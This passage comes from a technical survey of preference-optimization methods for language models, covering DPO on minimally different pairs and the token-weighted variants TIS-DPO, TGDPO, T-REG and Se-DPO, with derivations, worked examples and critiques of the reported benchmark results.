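Revised pairs improved models in several of the experiments described earlier. This may seem to conflict with the warning against similar responses, but the two are compatible partly because edit distance measures changes to the text, while CHES measures how similarly the model represents the two responses. "I can't help with that" and "Sorry, but this isn't something I'll assist with" share almost no words, but a model may represent them almost identically because both are refusals. Changing "safe" to "unsafe" is one edit and reverses the advice. A reviser who corrects a real error keeps the edit distance small while making a difference the model can represent. Pairing two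 equally good answers can produce a large edit distance with little difference in how the model represents them.

Jiang and colleagues' bands fit this account, since revised pairs did better than original pairs at nearly the same edit distance.

Razin and colleagues' negative result for edit distance comes from sorting pairs from general datasets, where two similar responses still usually differ in many places. So it doesn't show that a dataset made up entirely of one-word edits is safe, and the sentiment experiment suggests it isn't.

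The loss also matters. On D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' main benchmark, training on their revisions produced far larger gains with APO-zero than with DPO. Where a pair ends matters too, because pairs that branch at a pivotal token and stop there have no shared ending to lower the chosen response's probability. These pairs can still fail as "No" and "Never" did if the two tokens have nearly the same meaning for the model.

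Finally, Razin and colleagues infer that a fall in likelihood may often be harmless in settings like instruction-following, where DPO has improved many models.

### Near-identical tool calls

Calls to software tools are a natural test, because one wrong argument can spoil an otherwise correct call. In *Enhancing Tool Learning in Large Language Models with Hierarchical Error Checklists*, Cui, Yao and colleagues (2025) used a language model to insert typical errors into correct calls. In one pair, the user wants the area of a hexagon and the four largest numbers in a list. The rejected version differs only in also passing the argument "n": 4 to the area function, where it doesn't belong.

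When they ran DPO on these pairs, the gradient shrank towards 0, and the log-probabilities of the correct and incorrect calls both fell. They attribute the shrinking gradient to the margin staying close to 0, because near-identical responses have near-identical log-probabilities.

That cannot be quite right, because a margin of 0 gives DPO's coefficient its starting value of half of beta, and the two competing tokens at the first difference still get opposite pushes on their logits. The gradient also becomes small when training succeeds and the margin is large. The two cases can be distinguished by the loss, which stays near 0.693 if the model is learning nothing and approaches 0 if it already separates the pairs. The falling probability of correct calls is better evidence of trouble than a small gradient.

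Cui and colleagues switched to KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization), which compares each response with a reference point instead of with the other response in its pair. Llama-3.1-8B's combined score for tool names and arguments, averaged over five datasets, rose from 64.67 to 73.38. Their accuracy tables compare KTO with untrained models, another family of tool-calling models and PPO, but not with DPO, so they don't show how much DPO's falling probabilities reduce accuracy. Their argument that KTO avoids the problem also assumes that KTO gives the chosen response more weight than the rejected one, but whether it does depends on its settings and the state of training.

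### Protecting uncertain tokens in structured records

Fodeh and colleagues ran into the same problem when extracting records from text. Besides gradient dilution, they describe token erosion, in which a correct token can become less likely during training as long as other tokens offset the loss in the margin. Rare labels are the most at risk because the fine-tuned model already predicts them with low confidence.

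The two responses in each pair are designed to differ minimally. The chosen response is the correct record, and the rejected one is in a valid format but has a wrong label, a missing or extra entry, or a wrong link between entries. About 60% of the errors imitate confusions the fine-tuned model showed on held-out data, and the rest come from experts' notes on ambiguous cases.

TAB-PO keeps the DPO loss on these pairs and adds what they call a barrier:

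$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TAB-PO}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}+\lambda\cdot\underset{t:\;\pi_\theta(y^w_t)<\tau}{\text{average}}\bigl[-\log\pi_\theta(y^w_t\mid x,y^w_{<t})\bigr]$$

The average covers only chosen tokens with a current probability below $\tau$. The main settings were 0.87 for $\tau$ and 0.5 for both $\lambda$ and beta. In the weekday answer, "on" at 0.75 and "Thursday" at 0.5 would qualify, but "at" at 0.9 would not. If they were the only ones to qualify, each would get an extra upward coefficient of 0.25, the same size as DPO's own coefficient at the start. The barrier therefore trains uncertain tokens in the shared beginning, where DPO's two pushes cancel, and stops training each one only when its probability reaches $\tau$.

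The table shows F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, for Llama-3.1-8B. Each is an average over three runs.

| Training | Detailed labels, patient messages | Relations, scientific abstracts | Coreference, scientific abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 74.46 | 50.55 | 40.24 |
| DPO | 75.81 | 51.06 | 40.64 |
| DPOP | 75.59 | 51.04 | 41.06 |
| TAB-PO | 80.62 | 56.63 | 46.24 |

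Across six models, TAB-PO beat the best of six other losses in 39 of 42 comparisons. The gains are large, but the comparisons leave out the most informative baseline, DPO with a plain supervised term on all chosen tokens. On patient messages, raising $\tau$ to 0.95, which brings in more tokens, hardly changed the scores of a 3-billion-parameter model, and quadrupling $\lambda$ improved them. Much of the benefit may therefore come from extra supervised training on correct records rather than from the choice of tokens.

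Lowering $\tau$ to 0.25 cut the same model's score for detailed labels from 78.08 to 48.58, far below the 70.68 it reached with DPO and no barrier. One possible reason is that the barrier is averaged over the tokens that qualify, so when only a few very improbable tokens do, they share its full weight.

### What to check during a run

The chosen log-probability should be logged on held-out pairs, next to the margin, for the whole run, because a decline can start late. *ACPO* (2026), on models that handle images and text, reports that under DPO the chosen reward rose at first and declined markedly only after about step 1,000. For minimally different pairs, it helps to measure the change separately for tokens before, at and after the difference. If only the shared ending becomes less likely, that suggests cutting the pair short or masking that ending in the rejected response. If the deciding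 token itself becomes less likely, the two alternatives are probably too close in meaning for the model to tell apart.

The next step is to find out where the lost probability went. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) describes a squeezing effect, in which probability moves to outputs the model was already confident in while both labelled responses become less likely. For a pair that differs in one token, you can list the tokens at that position whose probabilities rose most, as Razin and colleagues did. For longer responses, you can sample answers to the same prompts before and after training, and count those that reverse the meaning, comply with a harmful request or break the required format. If the new answers are as good as the chosen ones, the displacement doesn't need to be fixed.

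It also helps to break the results down by similarity. One way is to score every pair by edit distance and by length-normalised CHES under the starting model, sort the pairs into about five bands by each measure, and train briefly on a few hundred pairs from each band. The bands are best compared on accuracy on the real task as well as chosen log-probabilities, since the two can give different results. A band that does harm under DPO may still be useful for another purpose. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) moves difficult pairs into supervised fine-tuning instead of discarding them, and on UltraFeedback with Llama-3-8B this consistently beat adding a supervised term to DPO.

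## Changing the loss so that tokens count unequally

Instead of building cleaner pairs, one can keep the pairs and multiply each token's log-ratio by a weight before adding it to the margin:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma(m_a),\qquad m_a=\beta\Bigl[\sum_t a^w_t\,\ell^w_t-\sum_t a^l_t\,\ell^l_t\Bigr]$$

Here $\ell_t$ is one token's log-ratio and $a_t$ is its weight. If every weight is 1, this is DPO. If training treats the weights as constants, the coefficient on a token's gradient is $\beta\,\sigma(-m_a)\,a_t$, the pair's shared coefficient times the token's weight.

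In the weekday pair, suppose "Thursday" and "Tuesday" get a weight of 1 and all other tokens get 0.2. With beta at 0.1, these are the coefficients at the start of training, positive for the chosen answer and negative for the rejected one:

| Tokens | DPO | Weights of 1 and 0.2 | The same weights, rescaled to average 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The meeting is on" | ±0.05, which cancel | ±0.01, which cancel | ±0.033, which cancel |
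| "Thursday" / "Tuesday" | ±0.05 | ±0.05 | ±0.167 |
| "at noon." | ±0.05 | ±0.01 | ±0.033 |

The weekday gets the same push as before, and the leftover push on "at noon." shrinks to a fifth of its earlier size. In the earlier calculation of token rewards, small changes to "at" raised DPO's margin from 0.157 to 0.188. With a weight of 0.2 on "at", they would raise it only to 0.163, so making harmless words unlikely would add little to the margin.

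The last column matters because beta and the weights enter the loss only as a product, so multiplying every weight by ten is the same as multiplying beta by ten. Some methods therefore rescale the weights to average 1, which here turns 1 and 0.2 into 3.33 and 0.67. The weekday then has an effective beta of 0.33. If the weekday accounts for the whole margin, the pair's coefficient halves once the odds of "Thursday" against "Tuesday" have grown 27-fold, compared with 59,049-fold under DPO. Comparing a weighted loss with DPO at the same nominal beta can therefore be misleading.

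### Whether the weighted loss still maximises a reward

DPO's loss follows from maximising reward minus a penalty for deviating from the reference model. The natural way to justify a weighted loss is to put the weights into that penalty, so that token $t$ contributes $\beta a_t$ times its log-ratio.

This works exactly if the weight depends only on the text before the token. The best policy then satisfies

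$$\beta\,a(s_t)\log\frac{\pi^*(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)}=r(s_t,y_t)+V^*(s_{t+1})-V^*(s_t)$$

and the values telescope as they did for DPO. In the two-token tree, doubling the price on the first token lowers the probability of opening with A from 0.75 to 0.634. The weighted log-ratios of AA add up to 0.762, which is again its reward (1.386) minus the value at the start (now 0.624). A fixed schedule that gives earlier tokens more weight, as in a method called D²PO, meets this condition.

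Most weights also depend on the token itself, since the point is to treat "Thursday" differently from "at". The sum then has an extra term:

$$\sum_t\beta\,a_t\,\ell_t=\sum_t r(s_t,y_t)-V^*(x)+\beta\sum_t\bigl[\bar a(s_t)-a_t\bigr]$$

where $\bar a(s_t)$ is the average weight of the tokens that the best policy might write at that position. The extra term cancels between two responses while their contexts and weights match, but generally not after they diverge. The weighted loss leaves it out.

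Treating each token as a separate problem leads to a similar difficulty. *TGDPO* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) solves for the best next token from its immediate reward alone, so each position has its own normalising term, $\beta a_t\log Z(s_t)$. Because these terms do not include the value of later states, they do not generally telescope, and they differ between the responses once the contexts differ.

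A larger weight gives a token a larger gradient, but it also ties that token more tightly to the reference model, as the tree shows. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that restricting the most important tokens may seem counterintuitive, but defends it on the grounds that these tokens dominate the reward, so the model has the most to gain from exploiting them.

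### Attention as a weight, and a bound on the error

AttentionPO, a method from Huang and colleagues, weights tokens using attention, the numbers that set how much each earlier token influences the current one in a language model. It prompts the reference model with both responses to output a single letter indicating the better one. Each response token's raw weight is the attention from that letter to the token in the last layer, averaged over attention heads. A second pass with the responses in the opposite order reduces position bias. AttentionPO then rescales the weights within each response to average 1.

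Models tend to attend heavily to the first token, whatever it is. In the two models studied, the first token received 12.55% and 8.25% of the weight, so Huang and colleagues reset its weight to the average.

These weights depend on later tokens and on the other response, so even the formula with the extra term does not apply. Huang and colleagues instead define a weighted log-probability for the whole response and follow DPO's derivation as if it were an ordinary log-probability. One step fails because the responses still come from the real policy, so the expression to minimise is not a KL divergence. They call the resulting policy near-optimal and bound its distance from the true optimum.

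Let $\delta$ be the largest deviation of any weight from 1, $C$ the largest size of any token's log-ratio, and $T$ the average response length, taken as equal for all the policies involved. The bound then simplifies to

$$\text{total variation distance}\;\le\;2\sqrt{\delta\,C\,T}$$

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of responses. It cannot exceed 1, so the bound is informative only if $\delta C T$ is below 1/4. In the data for one of the models, chosen responses averaged 269 tokens, and the most heavily weighted token in a response typically had about 33 times the average weight. With $\delta$ at 32, $C$ would have to be below 0.00003, so training could not change any token's probability by more than 0.003%.

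The bound is loose because the proof shows that both policies are close to DPO's, which is true only if the weights have little effect. The proof establishes that the error vanishes as the weights approach 1, but it guarantees nothing about the weights that AttentionPO uses, so the evidence for those weights has to come from experiments.

The results of those experiments are mixed. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, AttentionPO had a higher length-controlled win rate than DPO on AlpacaEval (60.8% against 49.0%) but a lower score on Arena-Hard (52.1% against 54.0%). With a version of Llama-3-8B that had only supervised fine-tuning, AttentionPO scored lower than DPO on AlpacaEval (21.6% against 22.9%) and higher on Arena-Hard (49.7% against 38.5%). The DPO models were existing checkpoints with separately tuned settings, so some of these gaps may come from differences in beta. Huang and colleagues tried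 other layers and other ways of extracting weights, but they did not try shuffling the weights among tokens, which would show whether it matters which tokens get which weights.

### TBPO compares next tokens

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *TokenRatio*, avoid having to justify weights after the fact by changing the preference model. DPO assumes that a labeller compares two complete responses. Their method, Token-level Bregman Preference Optimization (TBPO), assumes a preference at every position, between the chosen response's $t$-th token in its context and the rejected response's $t$-th token in its own:

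$$P(y^w_t\succ y^l_t)=\sigma\Bigl(\beta\,\ell^w_t-\beta\,\ell^l_t+\beta\log\frac{Z(s^w_t)}{Z(s^l_t)}\Bigr)$$

The last term corrects for comparing tokens in different contexts. It is 0 as long as the preceding tokens are the same in both responses. If the chosen response has already reached a better state, the term accounts for part of the preference, and the next token gets less of the credit.

Nobody can compute $Z$ exactly, so Nguyen and colleagues offer two approximations. TBPO-Q trains a small extra network to predict $\log Z$. TBPO-A instead defines the preference in terms of advantages, which replaces the correction with a difference between two KL divergences that can be estimated from the policy and the reference model.

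The loss averages over positions up to the end of the shorter response. It uses a Bregman divergence, one of a family of error measures built from convex functions, to measure the gap between the model's preference odds and those in the data. With the logistic member of that family, each position contributes $-\log\sigma(m_t)$, up to a constant factor, where $m_t$ is the expression in brackets above. Each position, not just each pair, has its own coefficient, $\beta\,\sigma(-m_t)$, which shrinks when the model gets that position right. Nguyen and colleagues use a different member of the family, with a parameter that shifts the emphasis between confident and uncertain comparisons.

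Comparing tokens by position works well for the weekday pair, where "Thursday" and "Tuesday" are both the fifth token, but it makes much less sense for separately written answers. Suppose the chosen answer is "Thursday at noon, in the reading room." and the rejected one is "Sure! According to the notice, the committee gathers every Tuesday at 12." TBPO then compares "Thursday" with "Sure" and "noon" with "According". The chosen answer has only nine tokens and "Tuesday" is the twelfth token of the rejected one, so the loss never penalises the mistake.

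Nguyen and colleagues prove that minimising their loss recovers the best token-level policy if the network is flexible enough and the data follow their preference model. Labels on whole responses can't confirm that the data follow this model, and there is reason to doubt it because of how the model combines probabilities. It multiplies the preference probabilities at each position to get the probability that a whole response is preferred. In the weekday pair, each of the four shared tokens contributes a factor of 0.5, so the probabilities of the two possible labels add up to at most 1/16 instead of 1.

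"Best" also has a narrower meaning here than in DPO's token-level derivation. TBPO defines its Q-values as if the reference model writes the rest of the response, while DPO's derivation defines them as if the best policy does. In the two-token tree, TBPO's ideal policy chooses A first with probability 0.739 instead of 0.75.

Even so, both variants of TBPO outperformed DPO on average across six benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. Llama-3-8B averaged 70.4 with TBPO-Q and 70.5 with TBPO-A, compared with 66.2 for DPO. Mistral-7B averaged 61.0 with TBPO-Q and 60.7 with TBPO-A, compared with 59.3 for DPO. The variants' similar scores suggest that the method of estimating the correction matters little.

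### Why TDPO does not rank tokens

TDPO, which Zeng and colleagues published in 2024, is short for Token-level Direct Preference Optimization, and its name suggests a weighting method. In fact every log-ratio in its loss has a weight of 1. Its basic version subtracts a second quantity from DPO's margin:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma(m-\kappa),\qquad \kappa=\beta\sum_t \text{KL}(s^l_t)-\beta\sum_t \text{KL}(s^w_t)$$

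Here $\text{KL}(s)$ is the divergence of the policy from the reference model over the whole vocabulary in context $s$. TDPO is called "token-level" because it computes this divergence at every position. It balances how far the policy drifts along one response against how far it drifts along the other. The divergence at each position depends on the context and not on which token the response contains there, so it can't single out a mistake.

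In the weekday pair, the two divergences cancel up to and including the position of the weekday, so $\kappa$ depends only on "at noon." If two responses end at the token where they first differ, the basic version of TDPO is identical to DPO. Zhu and colleagues found that TDPO's benchmark scores were generally close to DPO's.

### TIS-DPO weights tokens by two contrasting models

In *TIS-DPO*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024) add importance weights to TDPO. They argue that DPO would be most stable on a dataset in which every next token had the same expected reward. No such dataset exists, so they use importance sampling, which reweights samples from one distribution to represent another. The resulting weights are exponential in each token's reward.

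To estimate the reward, they compare a model that favours good responses, $\pi^+$, with one that favours bad responses, $\pi^-$:

$$a_t=\exp\Bigl(\pm\,\text{clamp}\Bigl(\log\frac{\pi^+(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi^-(y_t\mid s_t)},\,-0.5,\,1.5\Bigr)\Bigr)$$

The sign is plus for chosen tokens and minus for rejected ones, and the clamp sets any value outside the two limits to the nearer limit. A chosen token's weight therefore lies between 0.61 and 4.48, and a rejected token's between 0.22 and 1.65.

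Liu and colleagues obtained the contrasting models in three ways. They prompted one model to be harmless or harmful, fine-tuned two copies on the chosen and the rejected responses, or ran DPO once normally and once with the labels swapped. The table shows the share of responses to harmful prompts that Llama-Guard, a safety classifier, judged safe after training on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset:

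| Source of the weights | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (DPO) | 74.4% | 81.2% |
| Contrasting prompts | 75.9% | 80.1% |
| Two fine-tuned models | 89.6% | 93.6% |
| Two DPO models | 96.7% | 98.7% |

Prompting barely helped on this dataset, where other models had written the responses. On pairs that the model generated itself, prompt-based weights raised the share of safe responses from 49.8% with DPO to 68.3%.

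The gains from trained models are large, but they may not all come from finding the right tokens. The clamp lets chosen tokens count far more than rejected ones, which shifts the loss towards making the chosen response more likely. In a run on Reddit summaries, the chosen reward rose under TIS-DPO and fell under DPO. A lopsided loss could produce this difference even if the weights were spread arbitrarily over the tokens within each response.

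Liu and colleagues tested random weights, which cut the safe share for Llama-2-7B to 21%, but they describe these weights as random numbers between the clamp limits, −0.5 and 1.5. If so, about a quarter of the weights were negative and pushed tokens in the wrong direction. Shuffling the estimated weights within each response would have been a fairer control. Setting every weight to 1 gave 74.9%, about the same as DPO, so TDPO's divergence terms contributed almost nothing by themselves.

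### TGDPO uses an earlier DPO model as a guide

Zhu and colleagues train a model with DPO, read off its token rewards $\hat r_t$, and then train again from the start with weights of

$$a^w_t=1+\alpha\,\hat r_t,\qquad a^l_t=1-\alpha\,\hat r_t$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive constant. A chosen token counts for more if the earlier model gave it a positive reward, and a rejected token counts for more if its reward was negative.

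Their derivation leaves normalising terms that do not cancel, and they prove a theorem to justify dropping them. These terms add a constant to each pair's margin. Since $\sigma$ is increasing, the constant does not change which of two policies gives a given pair the higher preference probability.

That is correct for one pair, but training minimises a sum over many comparisons, where the constants matter. Suppose labellers choose one response over another four times out of five, and the dropped constant is 1. The correct weighted margin is then ln 4 − 1 = 0.386, but dropping the constant makes the target ln 4 = 1.386. Zhu and colleagues use the same theorem to recover SimPO, which has a target margin, and a DPO variant with a length penalty. Both methods add such a constant because it changes the trained model.

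On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with pairs ranked by PairRM, TGDPO scored 43.9% on AlpacaEval 2 and 34.3% on Arena-Hard, compared with 41.7% and 30.4% for DPO. TGDPO's scores also held up when training continued until the loss levelled off, while DPO's fell to 30.7% and 17.9%.

The published settings make it hard to attribute these gains to the weights. In this experiment $\alpha$ was 0.5 and the guiding model's beta was 0.01, so a token whose probability had grown by a factor of $e$ would get a weight of only 1.005. TGDPO should then behave almost exactly like DPO with the same main beta of 0.1, which scored 34.8% and 26.7%. Zhu and colleagues also report that a larger $\alpha$ makes the loss fall much faster, which such small differences in weight could hardly cause. Perhaps their code scales the rewards differently from the formula. It would help to print the weights in any reimplementation before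 interpreting its results.

### SePO selects tokens, and T-REG adds a regulariser

SePO (Selective Preference Optimization), by Yang and colleagues, also starts from DPO's token rewards, which it takes from a scoring model trained on part of the data. The main training run uses only the highest-scoring tokens of the chosen response and the lowest-scoring tokens of the rejected one. Selected tokens therefore have a weight of 1 and the rest have a weight of 0, with a correction for length.

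If SePO kept one token from each answer in the weekday pair, it would ideally keep "Thursday" and "Tuesday". If it kept three, those from the rejected answer could include "at" and "on", whose rewards in the earlier example were slightly negative. For the same reason, SePO would probably not select "on" from the chosen answer, so nothing would offset its push on the rejected copy of that token.

In *T-REG*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reproduced SePO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It scored higher than DPO on length-controlled AlpacaEval (48.5% against 47.0%) but lower on Arena-Hard (33.1% against 35.9%). They consider automatic token rewards too noisy to rely on alone, so T-REG keeps the full DPO loss and uses the token rewards only in an extra regularising term.

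Their rewards come from the reference model itself. One prompt asks it to rewrite the response to be better, and another asks it to make the response worse. Nobody generates the rewrites. The method only reads off how probable each original token would be as part of either one:

$$\hat r_t=\sigma\Bigl(\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x_{\text{better}},y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x_{\text{worse}},y_{<t})}\Bigr)-0.5$$

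The value of $\hat r_t$ lies between −0.5 and 0.5. The regulariser is $-\alpha\,\sigma(-m)\sum_t\beta\,\hat r_t\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)$, summed over both responses, with $\sigma(-m)$ treated as a constant. Adding its gradient to DPO's gives a chosen token the coefficient $\beta\,\sigma(-m)(1+\alpha\hat r_t)$ and a rejected token $-\beta\,\sigma(-m)(1-\alpha\hat r_t)$. These coefficients have the same form as TGDPO's weights, although T-REG leaves the margin unweighted. Zhou and colleagues tried values of $\alpha$ up to 0.5, so each token's weight stayed between 0.75 and 1.25 times its weight under DPO.

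These mild weights raised the scores to 50.8% and 40.3%. Replacing the prompts with token rewards from a DPO model gave 49.8% and 36.9%. A plain supervised term on the chosen response gave 46.0% and 32.7%, so extra training on good answers does not fully explain the benefit. Removing the factor $\sigma(-m)$ from the regulariser eliminated most of the gain.

T-REG, TGDPO and TIS-DPO change how training affects a shared beginning. A shared token with a positive score gets more weight in the chosen response than in the rejected one, so the two pushes no longer cancel and the token becomes more likely. A negative score makes it less likely. Under TIS-DPO, a shared token with a score of 0.4 has a weight of 1.49 in the chosen response and 0.67 in the rejected one. This leaves a net upward coefficient of 0.041 at the start of training, nearly as large as a full DPO push. This can help a model that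 is unreliable on the opening tokens, but the direction of the push depends entirely on the score.

### Weights from matching and from judges

OTPO, by Li and colleagues (2025), needs no scores for quality. It compares the hidden states of the two responses' tokens and solves an optimal transport problem, which asks for the cheapest way to move a quantity spread over one set of points onto another:

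$$\min_{\Gamma\ge 0}\;\sum_{i,j}\Gamma_{ij}\,\lVert h^w_i-h^l_j\rVert+\text{penalties},\qquad a^w_i\propto\sum_j\Gamma_{ij},\qquad a^l_j\propto\sum_i\Gamma_{ij}$$

$\Gamma_{ij}$ is the amount moved from chosen token $i$ to rejected token $j$. The penalties discourage leaving tokens out but don't forbid it, so a token with no close counterpart gets a low weight. This is meant to keep a remark found in only one response from dominating the comparison.

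OTPO's weighting makes sense for separately written answers, where much of the difference is incidental. It suits minimally different pairs less well. The shared opening tokens have identical hidden states, so OTPO matches them perfectly and gives them weight, although their gradients cancel. BMC's weights favour the tokens that differ. In Huang and colleagues' experiments with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, OTPO scored 2 points above DPO on length-controlled AlpacaEval and about 1 point below it on Arena-Hard.

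A judge model can also score parts of a response directly. *2D-DPO* scores each sentence of a response on several criteria, and its two dimensions are the sentences and the criteria. All tokens in a sentence share the weight derived from its scores. The paper reports better results than training on a single score per response. Sentence scores can distinguish a false sentence from a true one in a long answer, but each answer in the weekday pair is a single sentence, so all eight tokens would get the same weight.

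Judges struggle with finer divisions of a response. Huang and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct to split responses into phrases and rate each from 1 to 5. It often failed to reproduce the text accurately, and only 10,111 of about 60,000 training pairs had usable ratings. After five epochs of training on these pairs, the model scored 61.4% on Arena-Hard, compared with 52.1% with attention weights, but it did slightly worse on AlpacaEval. Coarse weights from an explicit judgement may therefore be as useful as fine-grained weights from attention.

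The methods differ in how unequal the weights can become and in what has to happen before the main training run:

| Method | Possible weights | Extra work |
|---|---|---|
| AttentionPO | 0 or more, averaging about 1 | Two forward passes per pair |
| TIS-DPO | 0.61 to 4.48 (chosen), 0.22 to 1.65 (rejected) | Two training runs, or forward passes with two prompts |
| TGDPO | Close to 1 if $\alpha$ and the rewards are small | One full DPO run |
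| SePO | 0 or 1, before the length correction | A DPO run on part of the data |
| T-REG | 0.75 to 1.25 with $\alpha$ at 0.5 | Two forward passes per response |
| OTPO | Higher for closely matched tokens | Hidden states and one matching problem per pair |
| 2D-DPO | One weight per sentence | A judge's scores for every sentence |

### Ways a weighting scheme can go wrong

A weighted loss can fall without any change in the policy. In the weekday pair, a margin of 0.157 gives a loss of 0.618. If the weekday's weight rises from 1 to 8 and all other weights drop to 0, the average weight is still 1, but the margin becomes 1.26 and the loss 0.25. A model that could adjust the token weights would learn to lower the loss this way. The usual protection is to compute the weights in advance or to block gradients through them.

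Fixed weights still make loss curves hard to compare. TGDPO gives extra weight to tokens that an earlier model separated easily, so its weighted margin can grow faster than DPO's even if the two policies are equally good. Comparing the unweighted margins is safer.

Weights can also reflect the length of the response instead of the importance of the token. Huang and colleagues list the tokens with the highest attention weights, and for one model most are words such as "True", "Neutral" and "No". These weights add up to 1 within each response. "True" averaged 0.124, but the average token in an eight-token response has a weight of 0.125. The list may therefore mostly show which words occur in short responses. Multiplying each weight by the response's length before averaging would remove this effect.

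Removing the length factor from the loss itself also changes what the model learns. When Huang and colleagues did this and raised beta to compensate, length-controlled AlpacaEval rose slightly, to 62.0%, but Arena-Hard fell from 52.1% to 44.6%.

Rarity can similarly distort scores based on probability ratios, because an unusual word can have very different probabilities under two models for reasons unrelated to quality. TIS-DPO's clamp and T-REG's logistic function limit the effect of any single token, but they don't correct a consistent bias. It is worth checking before training how strongly the weights correlate with token frequency, position, response length and the reference model's probabilities. If these explain most of the variation, a simple rule based on them would replace the scoring model.

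Errors in the scoring model carry over into the policy. When Huang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with attention weights from the weaker fine-tuned model, its AlpacaEval score fell from 60.8% to 48.5%, slightly below DPO's. Conversely, the stronger model's attention weights raised the weaker model's Arena-Hard score from 49.7% to 58.2%. TGDPO's results also depended on the source of its token rewards. Starting from another fine-tuned Llama-3-8B model, it scored 12.8% on AlpacaEval 2 with token rewards from DPO and 26.9% with rewards from SimPO.

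Positive weights can't reverse a label. If a good token in a rejected response has a weight below 1, its coefficient is still negative, so the loss pushes it down less strongly but doesn't push it up, although Zhu and colleagues suggest that it will become more likely. A wrong weight therefore mostly wastes part of the update, except in a beginning that both responses share, where it can determine whether a token is pushed up or down.

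Zhou and colleagues noted in 2024 that they knew of no benchmark for token rewards, and they judged their own by a few examples. The planted-error test described earlier also works for weights. The altered token should have one of the highest weights in the rejected response, and a harmless rewording should not. The test needs no training, so it can rule out a poor scoring model before a full training run.

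## Weights from the model's own rewards and gradients, and how the methods compare

Most of the weighting schemes described so far need a judge, a second model or an earlier training run to score the tokens. Others base their weights on quantities from the model being trained, such as its probabilities, implicit token rewards or gradients. One of these, GAW-PO, comes with a comparison of four weighting methods on the same data.

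### Weights that change during training

Se-DPO, published in August 2026, weights each token by the size of its implicit reward in the current policy. The derivation in *Se-DPO* treats a measured reward $\hat r_t$ as a true reward $r^*_t$ plus random noise with variance $\sigma_t^2$. The weights $c_t$ should then make the margin as steady as possible without weakening the signal:

$$\min_{c}\;\sum_t c_t^2\sigma_t^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_t c_t\,|r^*_t|=C \qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad c_t\propto\frac{|r^*_t|}{\sigma_t^2}$$

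In the earlier example, "Tuesday" had a reward of −0.110 and the "at" after it had −0.029. If both rewards had the same variance, "Tuesday" would get 3.8 times the weight of "at". If the reward for "Tuesday" had four times the variance of the reward for "at", the two weights would be about equal.

Se-DPO sets a token's weight by the size of its reward, whether positive or negative. If a token in the chosen response has a large negative reward, Se-DPO raises its weight, so training pushes harder to bring the token's probability back up. TGDPO instead lowers the weight of any chosen token with a negative reward.

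Since nobody can observe the true rewards or the noise, Se-DPO uses the measured reward in place of the true one and estimates the noise from the reference model's entropy, which is high when many next tokens are plausible. Entropy predicts the noise well for tokens with small rewards but less well for those with large ones, so Se-DPO feeds both the measured reward and the entropy into a neural network with 16 hidden units, which outputs the weight. Se-DPO then rescales the weights to average 1 within each response.

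All rewards are 0 at the start, so about the first 4% of training uses ordinary DPO. After this warm-up, Se-DPO recomputes the weights at every step. In one timing test, this made training about 7% slower.

One design choice is risky. Se-DPO trains the small network on the same preference loss as the policy, without the usual protection of fixed weights or blocked gradients. Rescaling stops it from inflating every weight but not from concentrating them. (The paper gives a different reason for rescaling, that the weights could shrink to 0 and trivially reduce the loss. But weights of 0 would hold the loss at 0.693. For a pair that the policy ranks correctly, larger weights are the shortcut.)

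### How far token importance drifts

The argument for changing the weights during training is that the token rankings change substantially. In an ordinary DPO run with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 2,000 pairs, the tokens with the largest rewards early and late in training overlapped by only 56%. In a separate run with Se-DPO, the correlation between the early and final weights was 0.493. The top fifth of tokens at the start shared 33.6% of its members with the top fifth at the end, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

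This shows that early weights are a poor guide to later ones, but not that the right weights change during training. Early rewards are tiny, so their ranking may be mostly noise, and the network that produces the weights is still learning. In the weekday pair, "Tuesday" is the mistake throughout training, though how much the model still has to learn about it can change.

The main control in *Se-DPO* has the same weakness. It freezes the weights at the end of the warm-up, when the rewards are least reliable, and it barely improved on DPO. Frozen weights from a finished run would be a fairer comparison.

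### Higher win rates, lower MT-Bench scores

The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. A reward model, either PairRM or ArmoRM, ranked the training responses. The AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard scores are raw win rates, and the MT-Bench scores are a judge model's average ratings out of 10.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2, PairRM | Arena-Hard, PairRM | MT-Bench, PairRM | AlpacaEval 2, ArmoRM | Arena-Hard, ArmoRM | MT-Bench, ArmoRM |
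|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.6% | 21.4% | 7.9 | 30.6% | 21.4% | 7.9 |
| DPO | 41.7% | 30.4% | 8.0 | 40.8% | 36.2% | 8.2 |
| Frozen weights | 42.3% | 31.2% | 8.0 | 41.2% | 38.3% | 8.1 |
| TGDPO | 43.9% | 34.3% | 8.0 | 42.5% | 40.5% | 7.9 |
| Se-DPO | 47.2% | 42.6% | 7.4 | 50.6% | 43.3% | 6.9 |

Se-DPO has the highest win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard and the lowest MT-Bench scores. With ArmoRM, it ended a full point below the untrained model on MT-Bench. With PairRM, it scored 9.4 or more on writing, role-play, science and the humanities, but only 4.5 on reasoning, 4.6 on coding and 3.9 on mathematics. There is no category breakdown for DPO, so the size of the loss in each category is unknown. Still, Se-DPO needs testing on both open-ended chat and questions with right answers, because it raises win rates on the first while its model does badly on the second.

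Longer answers explain little of the AlpacaEval gain. With ArmoRM, Se-DPO's answers averaged 2,215 characters, compared with 1,837 for DPO, but correcting for length reduces its lead only from 9.8 points to 9.2.

I would worry more about variation between runs.

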